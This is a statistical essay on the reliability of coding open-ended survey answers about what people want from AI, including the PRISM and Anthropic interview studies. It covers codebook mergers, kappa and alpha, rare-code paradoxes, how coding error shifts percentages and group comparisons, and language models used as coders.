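The published totals don't show how many people received both codes in a pair, so they give only a range for the merged percentage. It could be as low as the larger of the two percentages, if everyone with the less common code also has the more common one, or as high as their sum, if nobody has both.

| Change to the codebook | Published figures | Figure after the change |
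|---|---|---|
| Merge Truthful and Honest | 49% and 9% | 49% to 58% |
| Merge Helpful Friendship Love and Utility | 23% and 22% | 23% to 45% |
| Merge Helpful Friendship Love and Polite | 23% and 22% | 23% to 45% |
| Merge National Security Family and Social Order | 21% and 7% | 21% to 28% |
| Separate unexplained requests for facts from the rest of Truthful | 49% | More than 24% for unexplained requests |

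Truthfulness stays in first place after any one of these mergers, so that finding is fairly robust, but the order of the codes below it is not. Six codes lie between 18% and 23%, and a different decision about where "helpful" or "kind" belongs could put almost any of them second. A merger could also change "half of people want truth" to "most people want truth and honesty" without anyone rereading an answer.

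Splitting Truthful would do more damage to the headline. Most of the people under it simply used words such as "factual" or "accurate". Since they are a majority of 729 respondents, they make up more than 24% of the sample, only just ahead of Helpful Friendship Love. The others explained themselves in ways that can conflict:

- Some wanted all sides of a question so that they could form their own opinion.
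- Some wanted reliable or expert sources.
- A smaller group referred to science, peer review or fact-checking.
- Some wanted knowledge that political correctness or censorship might otherwise keep from them.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found these meanings by reading the answers, and they don't report a count for each. The meanings can conflict in practice. In a PRISM conversation about the safety of COVID vaccines, one participant regarded factually correct replies as propaganda. Someone like that and a doctor can both sincerely ask for truthful AI, but they would be unhappy with the same model for opposite reasons. More detailed codes would help only with people who explained what they meant. If someone wrote only "be accurate", a coder has no basis for choosing a narrower code.

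Influential was the study's most rejected trait, with 265 rejections (18%) and 12 requests, and this result depends even more on a definition. In the version of the prompt the researchers used, the code covers whether an AI should stay neutral or take a position, so anyone who asked for neutrality counted as rejecting influence. In the appendix's other version, Influential means to "influence and inspire others", and the researchers would have had no reason to count a respondent who asked for an unbiased AI.

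Many of these people had asked for an AI that is "impartial" or "objective". Others objected to influence itself and wanted AI to leave decisions to people. The study doesn't report how many were in each group. If all 265 had been coded as "wants impartiality", it would have been the eighth most requested value. If at least 190 had been coded that way, human-likeness would have replaced Influential as the most rejected trait, with 76 rejections (5% of respondents). The people who complained of bias disagreed about its direction, with some objecting to a Western or white male viewpoint and others to a "woke/liberal" one.

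The finding that guardrails are controversial depends on keeping two codes separate. The researchers calculate a controversy score by dividing the number of requests or rejections, whichever is smaller, by all mentions of the value. A score of 0.5 means an even split, and they treat anything above about 0.17 as controversial. Social Order, the guardrails code, scores 0.235 because 38 of the 162 people who mentioned it rejected it. The researchers also report that its supporters mostly gave the same reasons as people who asked for National Security Family, a code that nobody rejected. Merging the two codes would lower the score to 0.12 at most, which is below the threshold for controversy.

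The split is probably the better choice here, because a person can want AI to keep people from harm and still think that current guardrails amount to censorship. A merged code would hide the 38 objectors among hundreds of requests for safety. But anyone who quotes the finding should say that it concerns guardrails and not safety in general.

### Five pairs of figures from the same interviews

Anthropic coded the same 81,000 interviews in several ways, so readers can see how the rules for assigning labels change a result. Some figures come from replies to a particular question, while others come from classifiers that detected substantial discussion of a benefit or harm anywhere in the interview.

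| Subject | Coded from one question | Coded from the whole interview |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 8.4%, main wish | 33%, benefit |
| Time | 11.1%, main wish | 50%, benefit |
| Emotional support | 6.1%, main thing AI had done | 16%, benefit |
| Unreliability | 26.7%, concern | 37%, harm |
| Jobs | 22.3%, concern | 18%, harm |

The 8.4% for learning is the share of people whose main wish Claude judged to be learning. A nurse who hopes for less paperwork and would also like to learn Spanish counts only under work. The 33% includes everyone who talked in any depth about AI's benefits for learning. Most of them, 30% of all participants, had already seen those benefits for themselves, so the 33% mostly measures experience rather than desire. The 30% is the figure to use for how many users AI has helped to learn, while the 8.4% is the better guide to how many would put learning first.

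The two time categories have different definitions as well as different rules. "Time freedom" means getting time back from work and chores for family, hobbies or rest. The classifier for the whole interview covered time-saving, which can include finishing one report faster to start another. Half of the participants mentioned saving time, but this doesn't show that half want a shorter working day.

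The 6% figure for emotional support leaves out roughly half of the people who had some experience of it, evidently because each person received only one label. The categories for what AI had already done add up to 100%. When Anthropic searched the whole interview, 13% of participants described emotional support that they had received or observed at first hand, and another 3% expected it.

Single-label coding can't explain the gap for unreliability, because people could receive several labels for their concerns. The 26.7% comes from the question about concerns, which was about the future, so it is broadly the share who worry about unreliable AI in the future. The 37% comes from the whole interview, including the part where people described what AI had done for them so far, so it is closer to the share who complain about unreliability at all. Among participants, 29% had run into the problem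 themselves. Someone whose chatbot had invented a reference might mention it when describing past experience but talk about surveillance when asked about AI's development.

For jobs, the figure from the whole interview is the lower one. The "Jobs and economy" category covers inequality and stagnant wages as well as unemployment, while the classifier applied to the whole interview identified economic displacement, which is narrower. Searching more text raises a count only if the definition stays equally broad.

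Anthropic also merges its nine categories of main wishes. Each person has only one label, so the categories can be added exactly. Professional excellence is the largest of the nine, at 18.8%. In the discussion that follows, about a third of the wishes are for "making room for life", through more time, money or mental bandwidth. This fits the combined 34.3% for life management, time freedom and financial independence. About a quarter are for better and more fulfilling work, which fits the combined 27.5% for professional excellence and entrepreneurship. Merging the categories changes the most common wish from one about work to one about life outside work. Anthropic concludes that most people want AI to help them "live better, not simply work faster".

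That order depends on which group includes financial independence. Its definition includes generating income and building a business, which is close to entrepreneurship. Moving it to the work group would give 37.2% for work and 24.6% for making room for life, without changing any participant's label.

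## How agreement between coders is measured and what the numbers mean

Two coders reading the same interviews would assign some of the labels differently. Researchers usually report how well two coders agree as a single number, which they can calculate in many ways. *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) cites a comparison in which 20 indices of agreement gave significantly different results on the same data. The most widely used indices are Krippendorff's alpha in communication research and Cohen's kappa in most other fields.

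### Percent agreement and kappa

Percent agreement is the share of answers that two coders code the same way. Suppose two coders read 1,000 answers and decide whether "wants truthfulness" applies to each. Each coder says yes to 490 answers, and both say yes to 380. That leaves 110 answers where only the first says yes, 110 where only the second does, and 400 where neither does. They agree on 380 + 400 = 780 answers, or 78%.

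Part of this agreement would occur even if neither of them had read a word, just as two people tossing coins get the same result half the time. In 1960 the American psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a measure that corrects for this:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement, here 0.78. Pe is the agreement expected by chance if each coder had said yes and no equally as often as they actually did, but regardless of the answers' content. The numerator is how much the coders' agreement exceeded chance, and the denominator is the most it could have exceeded chance. Kappa is therefore 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement equal to chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

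In the example, the coders would both say yes by chance in 0.49 × 0.49 = 24% of cases and both say no in 0.51 × 0.51 = 26%, so the expected chance agreement, Pe, is 0.50. Kappa is (0.78 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.56, which means the coders' agreement was a little over halfway between chance and perfect.

Kappa is always lower than percent agreement unless the coders agree perfectly. How much lower depends on the number of categories and how evenly the coders use them. *Why That Robot?* (He, Zhang and Barfield, 2026) studied how Americans explained their choice of a robot's colour for particular jobs. Two coders placed each of 100 explanations in one of five categories and agreed on 78% of them, the same percentage as in the example above. But their kappa was 0.66, because with five categories chance agreement works out at only about 35%. When they chose among fifteen subcategories, they agreed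 on 64%, but kappa fell only to 0.60 because chance agreement drops to about 10%.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Do / De

Do, the observed disagreement, is 0.22 for "wants truthfulness". De is the disagreement expected by chance, which Krippendorff calculates slightly differently from Cohen. He pools both coders' decisions, which here makes 2,000 decisions, 980 of them yes. Two decisions drawn at random from the pool would differ with probability 2 × 980 × 1,020 / (2,000 × 1,999), or 0.50. Alpha is 1 − 0.22 / 0.50 = 0.56, the same as kappa. According to *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021), alpha is 0 when coders can't tell the answers apart, or when they assign codes as if drawing them at random from such a pool.

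Krippendorff's alpha also works with more than two coders and with answers that some of them skipped. It can count some disagreements as worse than others. For example, if one coder thinks a respondent wants guardrails and another codes the same answer as "rejects them", that can count as a worse disagreement than if the second coder had chosen "mixed".

Kappa and alpha differ when one coder uses a code much more than the other. Suppose the first coder still says yes 490 times, but the second says yes only 270 times, always to answers that the first also marked. They agree on 78% of answers, as before, and kappa is still 0.56, but alpha is slightly lower at 0.53. It is hard to tell from either coefficient that the first coder would report that 49% of people want truthfulness and the second would report 27%. Researchers should therefore publish each coder's totals alongside the coefficient.

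### The trouble with rare codes

Now suppose the same two people also code for "wants privacy". Each says yes to 50 answers, and 20 of those are the same.

| | Wants truthfulness | Wants privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Each coder says yes | 490 | 50 |
| Both say yes | 380 | 20 |
| Both say no | 400 | 920 |
| Percent agreement | 78% | 94% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0.56 | 0.37 |
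| Share of one coder's yeses that the other shares | 78% | 40% |

The coders agree more often about privacy, 94% of the time, but their kappa for it is much lower. Because most of their answers are no, chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, and kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.37. Alpha is also 0.37.

In 1990 two American medical researchers, Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti, described such results as a paradox, and the dispute over them has continued. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example in which two examiners judged whether 60 animals' eyes were acceptable for breeding and agreed on 53 of them (88%). Kappa was only 0.18 because they had both accepted 52 and both rejected only one. The article also presents an altered version of the data, in which the 53 agreements are divided almost evenly between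 yes and no. Agreement is still 88%, but kappa rises to 0.77.

Critics also object to how kappa defines chance agreement. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* explains that Cohen's formula treats coders as if they were always guessing. Real coders may say no to 920 answers because they can see that those people didn't mention privacy, but kappa attributes most of that agreement to chance. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) responded to the paradoxes by proposing a coefficient called AC1, which assumes very little chance agreement when one answer dominates. AC1 is 0.56 for truthfulness, the same as kappa, but 0.93 for privacy.

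Whether kappa or AC1 is the better measure of agreement about privacy depends on what researchers want to know. Vach and Gerke point out in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* that the two coefficients compare observed agreement with conceptually different things, so a researcher can't simply replace a disappointing kappa with AC1. Kappa's defenders think a coefficient should be low when coders can't find the same cases. Krippendorff adds that if nearly all the codes are the same, the data contain little information about whether the coders can tell different kinds of answers apart.

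An extreme case supports the defenders of kappa, at least for studies of open answers. Suppose two coders each mark 20 of the 1,000 respondents as wanting privacy, but never mark the same person. They agree on 96% of answers, and AC1 is also 0.96, while kappa is −0.02. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* presents a negative kappa of this kind as part of the paradox, but it is reasonable here because the researchers would report that 2% of people want privacy when their coders can't agree on a single one of them. The coders agree only on who didn't ask for privacy, which was mostly easy to judge because most people wrote about something else.

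In the less extreme case, the 0.37 is also close to the 40% overlap in the last row of the table, which is the figure most readers would want. If researchers published this overlap for every rare code, readers could judge the agreement themselves without deciding whether kappa is a good measure.

As critics say, a few matches can change kappa a lot when a code is rare. The coders agreed on 20 people who want privacy. If they had agreed on five more, kappa for that code would have risen from 0.37 to 0.47. Five more matches on truthfulness, a more common code, would have raised its kappa only from 0.56 to 0.58.

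### Where the cut-offs come from

Researchers often describe their kappa values using the scale in Landis and Koch's *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977). Values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect".

Landis and Koch introduced these labels as benchmarks for discussing one example. Two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, had read each other's patient records and sorted the patients into four groups, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. They agreed on 43% of the 149 Winnipeg patients and 48% of the 69 in New Orleans, which gives kappas of about 0.21 and 0.30. Landis and Koch called their divisions "clearly arbitrary" and gave no evidence that a study with a kappa of 0.61 leads to sounder conclusions than one with 0.60.

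The labels are also easy to apply loosely. He et al. describe both of their kappas, 0.66 and 0.60, as substantial, but 0.60 is moderate on Landis and Koch's scale.

Krippendorff sets stricter cut-offs. He advises researchers to rely on codes with an alpha of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.80. He and his colleagues first adopted these cut-offs as a reporting policy for a 1960s study of television violence, and he has said that the right level depends on how serious the consequences of a wrong conclusion would be. *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa*, a chapter from a statistics textbook, also says that what counts as good agreement depends on the use.

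A cut-off for kappa is useless without knowing what decision the coding will inform. A kappa of 0.56 is probably enough to establish that more people ask an AI for truthfulness than for humility, but it is a poor basis for saying that slightly more ask for friendliness than for politeness.

Researchers can also reach a cut-off by changing the categories. In a worked example from *Inter-Coder Agreement*, two coders sort 86 items into three categories, and alpha is 0.686. Merging two of the categories raises alpha to 0.789 without any recoding. Similarly, merging "truthful" with "honest" would remove every disagreement about which of the two applies, so the coders would look more reliable even though they understood people no better. In the worked example, dropping the largest category instead leaves four items. The coders agree on three of them, but alpha is 0 because one coder never used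 one of the two remaining categories.

### The agreement figures for the PRISM answers

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale report three kappas for their coding of what people want from AI.

| Comparison | Answers | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 10% sample, about 150 | 0.49 |
| Person and language model | Same sample | 0.55 |
| Person and language model | All 1,500 | 0.51 |

They describe this as moderate agreement and attribute it to the subjectivity of coding values. Kappa can't show whether that explanation is correct. All three figures are well below 0.667.

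Each figure is a weighted average of the kappas that the researchers calculated for each code, to allow for some codes being much more common than others. (This is different from what statisticians call weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses.) The researchers don't state the weights, but the obvious choice is how often each code occurs. If they used the first coder's counts, truthfulness makes up about 16% of the average, and the 31 codes with fewer than 50 mentions each, including privacy and humility, together make up less than 5%.

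An average like this is almost no guide to agreement on the rare codes. If the two coders had agreed no better than chance on all 31 of them, the overall figure would be only about 0.02 lower than if they had agreed on them as closely as on the rest. The first coder never used nine of the codes. If the second coder didn't use them either, kappa is undefined for them, because the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

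The average also leaves the kappa for truthfulness uncertain. Truthfulness has a weight of 16%, so its kappa could be 0.80 if the other codes averaged 0.43, or 0.30 if they averaged 0.53. It is probably high, since most requests for truth used obvious words. Kappa is probably lower for Helpful Friendship Love, which the two coders understood differently, and for Customisation, where the researchers report the same problem.

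Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale don't give a kappa for any individual code in their paper or its appendices, so readers can only guess how reliably each code was applied. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, which proposes a kappa for answers that can receive several codes, advises researchers to calculate and check the value for each category, because the overall value can hide problems in a single one. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale must already have calculated these values in order to average them. With one more column in the results table, they could have shown readers how far to trust the 49%.

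### The coder who had seen the model's output

The language model agreed with a person slightly more (0.55) than a second person did (0.49). These figures can't show that the model codes better than the second person, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale don't claim that it does.

The main reason is that the first coder saw the model's results before her full coding pass. Suppose the model had marked requests to admit uncertainty as both Prudent and Interpretability, and she found this reasonable and did the same. Her codes would then match the model's more often, and the second coder, who hadn't seen the model's results, would seem to disagree with her more. Part of the 0.55 may therefore measure the model's influence on her.

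The researchers acknowledge this risk of contamination but think it is limited, partly because the first coder had read the answers and tried out codes on some of them before any model was involved. The second coder also worked independently of the model, so the researchers regard the 0.49 as a cleaner check. The first coder noticed that seeing the model's output had made her more alert to one code, Obedient, which she gave to 5% of respondents as a request, but she wasn't aware of any other systematic influence. The researchers also never revised the model's codes.

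This reply is candid, but it doesn't make the comparison reliable. The early coding used provisional codes, so it could not have settled how she read the final 51. People also often fail to notice what has influenced them. The second coder's independence makes the 0.49 more trustworthy, but not the 0.55. Even the 0.49 isn't fully independent of the model, because one of the two coders had seen its output, which could have moved her closer to the second coder or further away.

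Even if she had never seen the output, 150 answers would still be too few to draw much from a gap of 0.06. Agreement between the person and the model was 0.51 on all 1,500 answers, so the choice of sample alone seems to have changed it by 0.04.

The other is that both figures presumably measure agreement with the first coder, whose codes aren't necessarily correct. In the robot study, He and colleagues compared Google's Gemini with each of their two coders separately. For the five main categories, the coders' kappa with each other was 0.66, while Gemini's was 0.61 with one and 0.73 with the other. If they had compared Gemini only with the one it agreed with less, it would have looked worse than a human coder, and if only with the other, better.

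Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale could make a fairer comparison without any new coding by calculating the agreement between the second coder and the model on the sample, since neither had access to the other's codes. If that figure were also around 0.55, it would be reasonable to say that the model agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other.

### How many answers coders need to share

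Researchers calculate agreement from a sample of answers that two people have both coded, and a different sample would give a different number. The table shows the approximate 95% margin of error for kappa, calculated with the standard formula, for the two codes in the worked example.

| Answers coded twice | Wants truthfulness (kappa 0.56) | Wants privacy (kappa 0.37) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ± 0.30 | Too few to estimate |
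| 100 | ± 0.16 | ± 0.40 |
| 150 | ± 0.13 | ± 0.32 |
| 1,000 | ± 0.05 | ± 0.13 |

The highest agreement among the recent studies of attitudes to AI comes from one of the smallest samples. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* surveyed 200 Americans, and two coders tested their agreement on 30 answers. Their alpha was 0.87 for what makes an AI seem socially intelligent and 0.89 for worries about such AI, both well above Krippendorff's stricter cut-off.

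Thirty answers give only a rough estimate of how well coders agree. If a code applies to half of the answers and two coders agree on 28 of the 30, kappa is 0.87. But that result is compatible with a true agreement rate of about 78% to 99%, which corresponds to a kappa between 0.56 and 0.98. One more disagreement would have lowered the measured kappa to 0.80. The published alphas are probably more precise because they combine many codes (13 for social intelligence). Still, all the coding decisions concern answers from the same 30 people, and one long, confusing answer can produce several disagreements.

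The test gives little evidence of how reliably rare codes were applied. Only six of the 200 respondents (3%) said that an AI shows social intelligence by being trustworthy. If the researchers drew the 30 test answers at random, there was more than a one in three chance that none came from those six people. The researchers do caution that their low-prevalence codes are exploratory.

Adding Claude, which coded the remaining answers, as a third coder on the same 30 lowered alpha to 0.82 for the first question and 0.84 for the second. A three-way alpha is roughly the average of the agreement between each pair of coders. The two people agreed at 0.87 and 0.89, so Claude's agreement with each of them must have averaged about 0.80 and 0.82. That is still good, and it is more relevant to the rest of the data, which Claude coded, but readers have to calculate it themselves.

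Even a larger test sample may contain too few examples of a rare code to measure how well coders agree on it. He et al. had 100 answers coded twice, but the category for explanations based on identity or social stereotypes covers 1.2% of their data, so the test sample probably contained about one such answer. This category's reliability matters most to their argument because their study is about racial bias in how people choose robots. The kappa of 0.66 almost entirely reflects agreement on the other four categories.

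Small samples also make it hard to tell whether a revised codebook is better than the old one. Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Flexible*, asked 60 people about a chatbot whose personality they could adjust. Two coders sorted the comments, aiming for a kappa of at least 0.60. They got 0.68 for comments on particular personality traits and 0.706 for comments on the overall experience. The researchers then clarified the definitions, replaced ambiguous codes and added rules about which code takes precedence. In the second round, kappa rose to 0.816 for the trait comments but fell to 0.606 for the overall comments.

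The paper doesn't explain why kappa fell. The new codes may have suited one set of comments better than the other, or the revision may have changed how common each code was, which affects kappa by itself. The fall may also be due to chance. The paper doesn't say how many comments the coders shared, but with 60 or so, a drop of 0.10 would not be unusual. It calls the second round "post-consensus", meaning that the coders had discussed their earlier disagreements. If they reused comments they had already discussed, the 0.816 is probably too high. Both figures passed the target, one by 0.006.

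Ranking these studies by their coefficients would be misleading because the coding conditions differed. The two people who coded for social intelligence had built their 13-code codebook together. The second PRISM coder worked with 51 codes, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale think agreement would have been higher if the coders had developed the codebook jointly and discussed it. The PRISM coding, with a kappa of 0.49 from 150 answers and 51 abstract values, may have been just as careful as the social intelligence coding, with an alpha of 0.87 from 30 answers and 13 observable behaviours.

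To estimate kappa to within 0.1, two coders would both need to code the same 260 or so answers for a code like "wants truthfulness", and about 1,600 for a rarer one like "wants privacy", which is more than the whole PRISM dataset. Researchers can reduce the number needed for rare codes by picking out answers that are likely to contain them, for example by searching for "privacy" and "data", and having both people code those along with a random selection of the rest. They would then have to give the selected answers less weight when calculating kappa, because overrepresenting privacy in the sample would make the coders look more reliable than they are.

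## How coding errors change percentages, rankings and group differences

Agreement figures show how often coders differ, but they don't show how far off a percentage could be. Many researchers improve their coding until agreement passes a cut-off and then ignore the remaining disagreement. Grimmer, King and Superti (2015), in *The Unreliability of Measures of Intercoder Reliability*, argue that this is safe only when agreement is near-perfect, because coders with the same level of agreement can produce quite different errors in the percentages.

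To work out the error in a percentage, researchers need to know the coder's sensitivity and specificity for each code. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the coder finds, and specificity is the share of other answers that the coder leaves out. A true case is an answer that a careful reader would give the code if they applied the codebook correctly.

### From error rates to percentages

Suppose that 23 of 1,000 people are worried about existential risk from AI. A coder with a sensitivity of 0.80 finds 18 of them. If the coder's specificity is 0.95, the coder also wrongly applies the code to 5% of the other 977 people, or 49. The total is 67 people, or 6.7%, which is the share Anthropic reported for existential risk in its 81,000 interviews.

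As a formula:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

The first term counts the true cases the coder found, and the second counts the false ones. Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For existential risk, the corrected share is (0.067 − 0.05) / 0.75, or 2.3%. For the 49% of PRISM respondents who asked for truthfulness, the same error rates give (0.49 − 0.05) / 0.75, or about 59%. The same coder would therefore nearly triple the share for existential risk and understate the share for truthfulness by about ten points.

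The rates of 0.80 and 0.95 are illustrative and were not measured for Anthropic's classifier or the PRISM coder. Other plausible rates give very different results.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True share if observed is 6.7% | True share if observed is 49% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 2.3% | 59% |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.9% | 49% |
| 0.80 | 0.99 | 7.2% | 61% |
| 0.60 | 0.99 | 9.7% | 81% |

Specificity matters most for a rare code, because nearly everyone is a non-case and even a small error rate among them can produce many false positives. For a common code, missed cases usually matter more. With the rates in the first row, the two kinds of error cancel out when the true share is 20%, so the coder reports the correct percentage even though a fifth of the people who received the code shouldn't have.

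The published figures limit how high the error rates could have been. Anthropic also reported concerns about geopolitics at 2%. A coder who wrongly gave that code to 5% of non-cases would almost certainly have reported at least 5%, so the specificity for geopolitics must have been about 0.98 or higher. Existential risk is also a fairly distinctive subject, so 0.95 may be too low for it, and the true share may be much closer to 6.7% than to 2.3%. But 0.95 is still plausible, because in another study Anthropic found that people and Claude gave the same label in 84% to 94% of cases, depending on the category.

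False positives can also mislead researchers about who holds a view. In the first example, 49 of the 67 people coded as worried about existential risk aren't worried about it. If a researcher then looked up the jobs or countries of those 67 people, the results would mostly describe people who don't have that worry.

### Why a large sample doesn't help

With 80,508 participants, the sampling error for a share of 6.7% is about 0.2 percentage points. This is how much the figure would typically vary if Anthropic drew random samples of this size from the same population, and it is optimistic because the participants were volunteers. In the example, coding error moves the figure by 4.4 points, about 25 times the sampling error.

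A larger sample reduces sampling error, because people who are unusual in opposite directions increasingly balance out, but it doesn't reduce systematic coding error. If a classifier mistakes complaints about unreliable chatbots for fears of losing control of AI, it will do so as often in the second 40,000 interviews as in the first. Doubling the sample doubles both the true cases and the false ones, so the percentage stays just as wrong while its margin of error narrows.

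Adding coders may not help either. Grimmer and colleagues give an example in which 70% of documents belong to a category. One coder classifies 80% of documents correctly and reports that 62% belong, and another classifies 90% correctly and reports 66%. Their average, 64%, is still too low because both coders' errors pull the estimate toward 50%.

Readers can easily assume that a published confidence interval accounts for coding errors when it doesn't. Anthropic's economic analysis of the interviews, for example, shows 95% confidence intervals around the productivity gains that a Claude classifier inferred for people in different occupations. An interval calculated in the usual way gets narrower as more people from an occupation take part, even if the classifier misreads them all in the same way.

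### Rankings

If two codes have the same sensitivity and specificity, and the coder does better than chance, coding error brings their percentages closer together but can't reverse their order. Usually, though, one code is easier to recognise than the other, and then the order can change.

In Anthropic's interviews, 22.3% of people raised jobs and the economy and 21.9% raised the loss of human autonomy. If both codes had a sensitivity of 0.80, and specificity was 0.95 for jobs and 0.96 for autonomy, the true shares would be 23.1% and 23.6%, and autonomy would rank above jobs. Unreliability, raised by 26.7%, is more secure in first place. Its specificity would have to be as low as 0.89, with jobs still at 0.95, for it to tie with jobs.

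The PRISM ranking below truthfulness could easily change for the same reason. Helpful Friendship Love has 23% and Prudent has 18%. Requests for friendliness usually contain an obvious word, while requests for careful thinking are worded in many ways, so the coder could miss more of them. If the coder made no false positives but found 90% of the friendliness requests and only 70% of the requests for careful thinking, the true shares would both be about 26%, with Prudent slightly ahead.

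Single-label coding makes rankings more sensitive to mistakes, because each misplaced answer lowers one category and raises another. In Anthropic's study, professional excellence is the most common wish, 5.1 points ahead of personal transformation. Moving about 2,050 people, or 2.6% of participants, from the first category to the second would close the gap. Personal transformation is only 0.2 points ahead of life management, so moving about 80 people would make them equal.

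### Differences between groups

If a coder makes errors at the same rates in two groups, the errors shrink any true difference between the groups but don't create one where none exists. The observed difference equals the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). With the illustrative rates, this factor is 0.75, so true percentages of 20% and 10% would be observed as 20% and 12.5%.

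Unequal error rates can create an apparent difference between groups that don't differ. Suppose 15% of people in each of two regions worry about surveillance, and the coder's sensitivity is 0.80 in both. If specificity is 0.95 in the first region, the observed share is 0.12 + 0.05 × 0.85, or 16.3%. If specificity is 0.90 in the second, the observed share is 0.12 + 0.10 × 0.85, or 20.5%. A standard test would find this four-point gap highly significant with 10,000 people in one region and 23,000 in the other, roughly the numbers Anthropic had in East Asia and North America.

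A classifier's error rates could differ between regions. Participants used 70 languages, and it may classify some more accurately than others. It also has more chances to find something that isn't there when people talk at length, and to miss a worry when people only hint at it.

The table lists some of the regional gaps Anthropic reported and the coding errors that could produce them. The last column shows how low specificity would have to be in the place with the higher observed share to account for the whole gap. It assumes that the true shares are equal, that sensitivity is 0.80 in both places, and that specificity is 0.95 in the place with the lower observed share.

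| Concern | Higher share | Lower share | Specificity needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance and privacy | Western Europe, 17% | East Asia, 7% | 0.85 |
| Jobs and economy | North America, 24.6% | Sub-Saharan Africa, 18.2% | 0.87 |
| Governance | North America, 18% | East Asia, 12% | 0.88 |
| Cognitive atrophy | East Asia, 18% | All participants, 16.3% | 0.93 |
| Loss of meaning | East Asia, 13% | All participants, 11.7% | 0.94 |

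The surveillance gap is hard to explain by coding error alone, because the classifier would have to make three times as many false positives in Western Europe as in East Asia. But a difference in specificity of one or two percentage points between the groups would be enough to explain the last two gaps, and nobody would notice it without checking.

Anthropic uses these figures to argue that people in the West worry about who controls AI, while people in East Asia worry more about what using it does to people. The overall pattern supports this better than the small individual gaps do. If the classifier simply missed more concerns in East Asian languages, all four figures would be lower there, but two are lower and two are higher. Coding error could explain the pattern only if it affected different codes in opposite directions.

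Another regional finding is more vulnerable to coding errors. Anthropic reports that concerns were broadly less common in Africa, South and Southeast Asia, and Latin America. In Sub-Saharan Africa, 18% of people were coded as having no concerns, compared with 8% in North America. If Claude missed more of the concerns people expressed in these regions, the results would show the same pattern, with almost every concern appearing less common and more people appearing to have none. People in these regions were also more positive about AI overall, which suggests that the difference is at least partly real, though Claude rated their sentiment from the same transcripts. Researchers could settle this by having people code a few hundred interviews from each region.

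### The demographic differences in the PRISM answers

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale used regressions to estimate how much more or less often each group requested a value, holding other characteristics constant. Men, for example, were 12.5 percentage points less likely to ask for helpfulness, friendship and love. People with a graduate or professional degree were 10.7 points more likely to ask for truthfulness, and Latin Americans were 13.3 points less likely to do so.

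They had no hypotheses beforehand, so they used the data to choose which comparisons to make. For each value, they first ran a LASSO, a kind of regression that shrinks weak predictors toward zero, on ten characteristics including age, education, region and use of language models. They merged the categories that seemed not to matter into a group called "other". Then they ran an ordinary regression on the reduced set of categories, using the same answers, and reported the p-values.

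A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the groups did not actually differ. It is correct only if researchers chose the comparison without looking at the result. If they pick the groups that differ most and then test them on the same data, some differences will look significant because chance made them large enough to be picked. Researchers can avoid this by choosing comparisons using half of the answers and testing them on the other half.

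The number of comparisons adds to the problem. The appendix contains 16 regressions with roughly 540 coefficients, of which 46 have p-values below 0.05. If no groups differed, we would still expect about 27 by chance. In the five regressions where the first step merged no categories, 4% of the coefficients are significant, slightly below the 5% expected by chance, compared with 12% in the other eleven. Some of that excess may reflect real differences, and merging categories also makes the remaining comparisons more precise. But choosing and testing comparisons on the same data would also produce an excess.

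Some of the results also depend on small choices. Men were significantly more negative about AI guardrails when the researchers grouped mixed views with negative ones (p = 0.013), but not when they left mixed views out (p = 0.053). Only 162 people mentioned guardrails. Two regional results are significant in the text but not in the appendix. The p-value for Central and Eastern Europeans' greater interest in customisation is 0.040 in the text and 0.051 in the appendix. For Sub-Saharan Africans' lower interest in diverse perspectives, it is below 0.020 in the text and 0.051 in the appendix. The text and the tables presumably come from slightly different versions of the analysis.

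The gender difference in requests for helpfulness, friendship and love is the most convincing. It is more than five times its standard error, so it would remain statistically significant even after a strict adjustment for 540 comparisons. The codebook might explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it. "Be helpful" fits both this code and Utility, so if men more often wrote only "be helpful" and the coder tended to file that under Utility, a difference in wording would look like a difference in values. But men should then have been well ahead on Utility, and they were ahead by only about two points, with a margin of five either way.

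Differences in what education groups want are hard to separate from differences in how they word it. A coder can easily recognize a wish for prudence in "critically evaluate evidence" but is more likely to miss it in "think before you speak". If graduates' wording is closer to the codebook's, the coder will miss a smaller share of their requests for prudence, and graduates will seem to want it more than other people do, even if both groups want it equally.

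Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale call this analysis exploratory, meant to generate hypotheses rather than test them, and warn that the differences might not reappear if people were asked directly. A developer would therefore be wrong to cite the study as showing that Latin Americans care less about truth. Since a language model also coded all 1,500 answers, the researchers could easily rerun the regressions with its codes. Differences that appeared with only one set of codes would be poor candidates for further study.

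### What happened when coders recoded party manifestos

Political scientists have measured coding errors in a much older project, the Comparative Manifesto Project. It divides parties' election manifestos into short statements and codes each one. It then calculates a score for each party's position from the shares of left-wing and right-wing statements. Researchers have used these scores widely because no other source tracks party positions over such a long period. But nearly every manifesto was coded only once, by one person.

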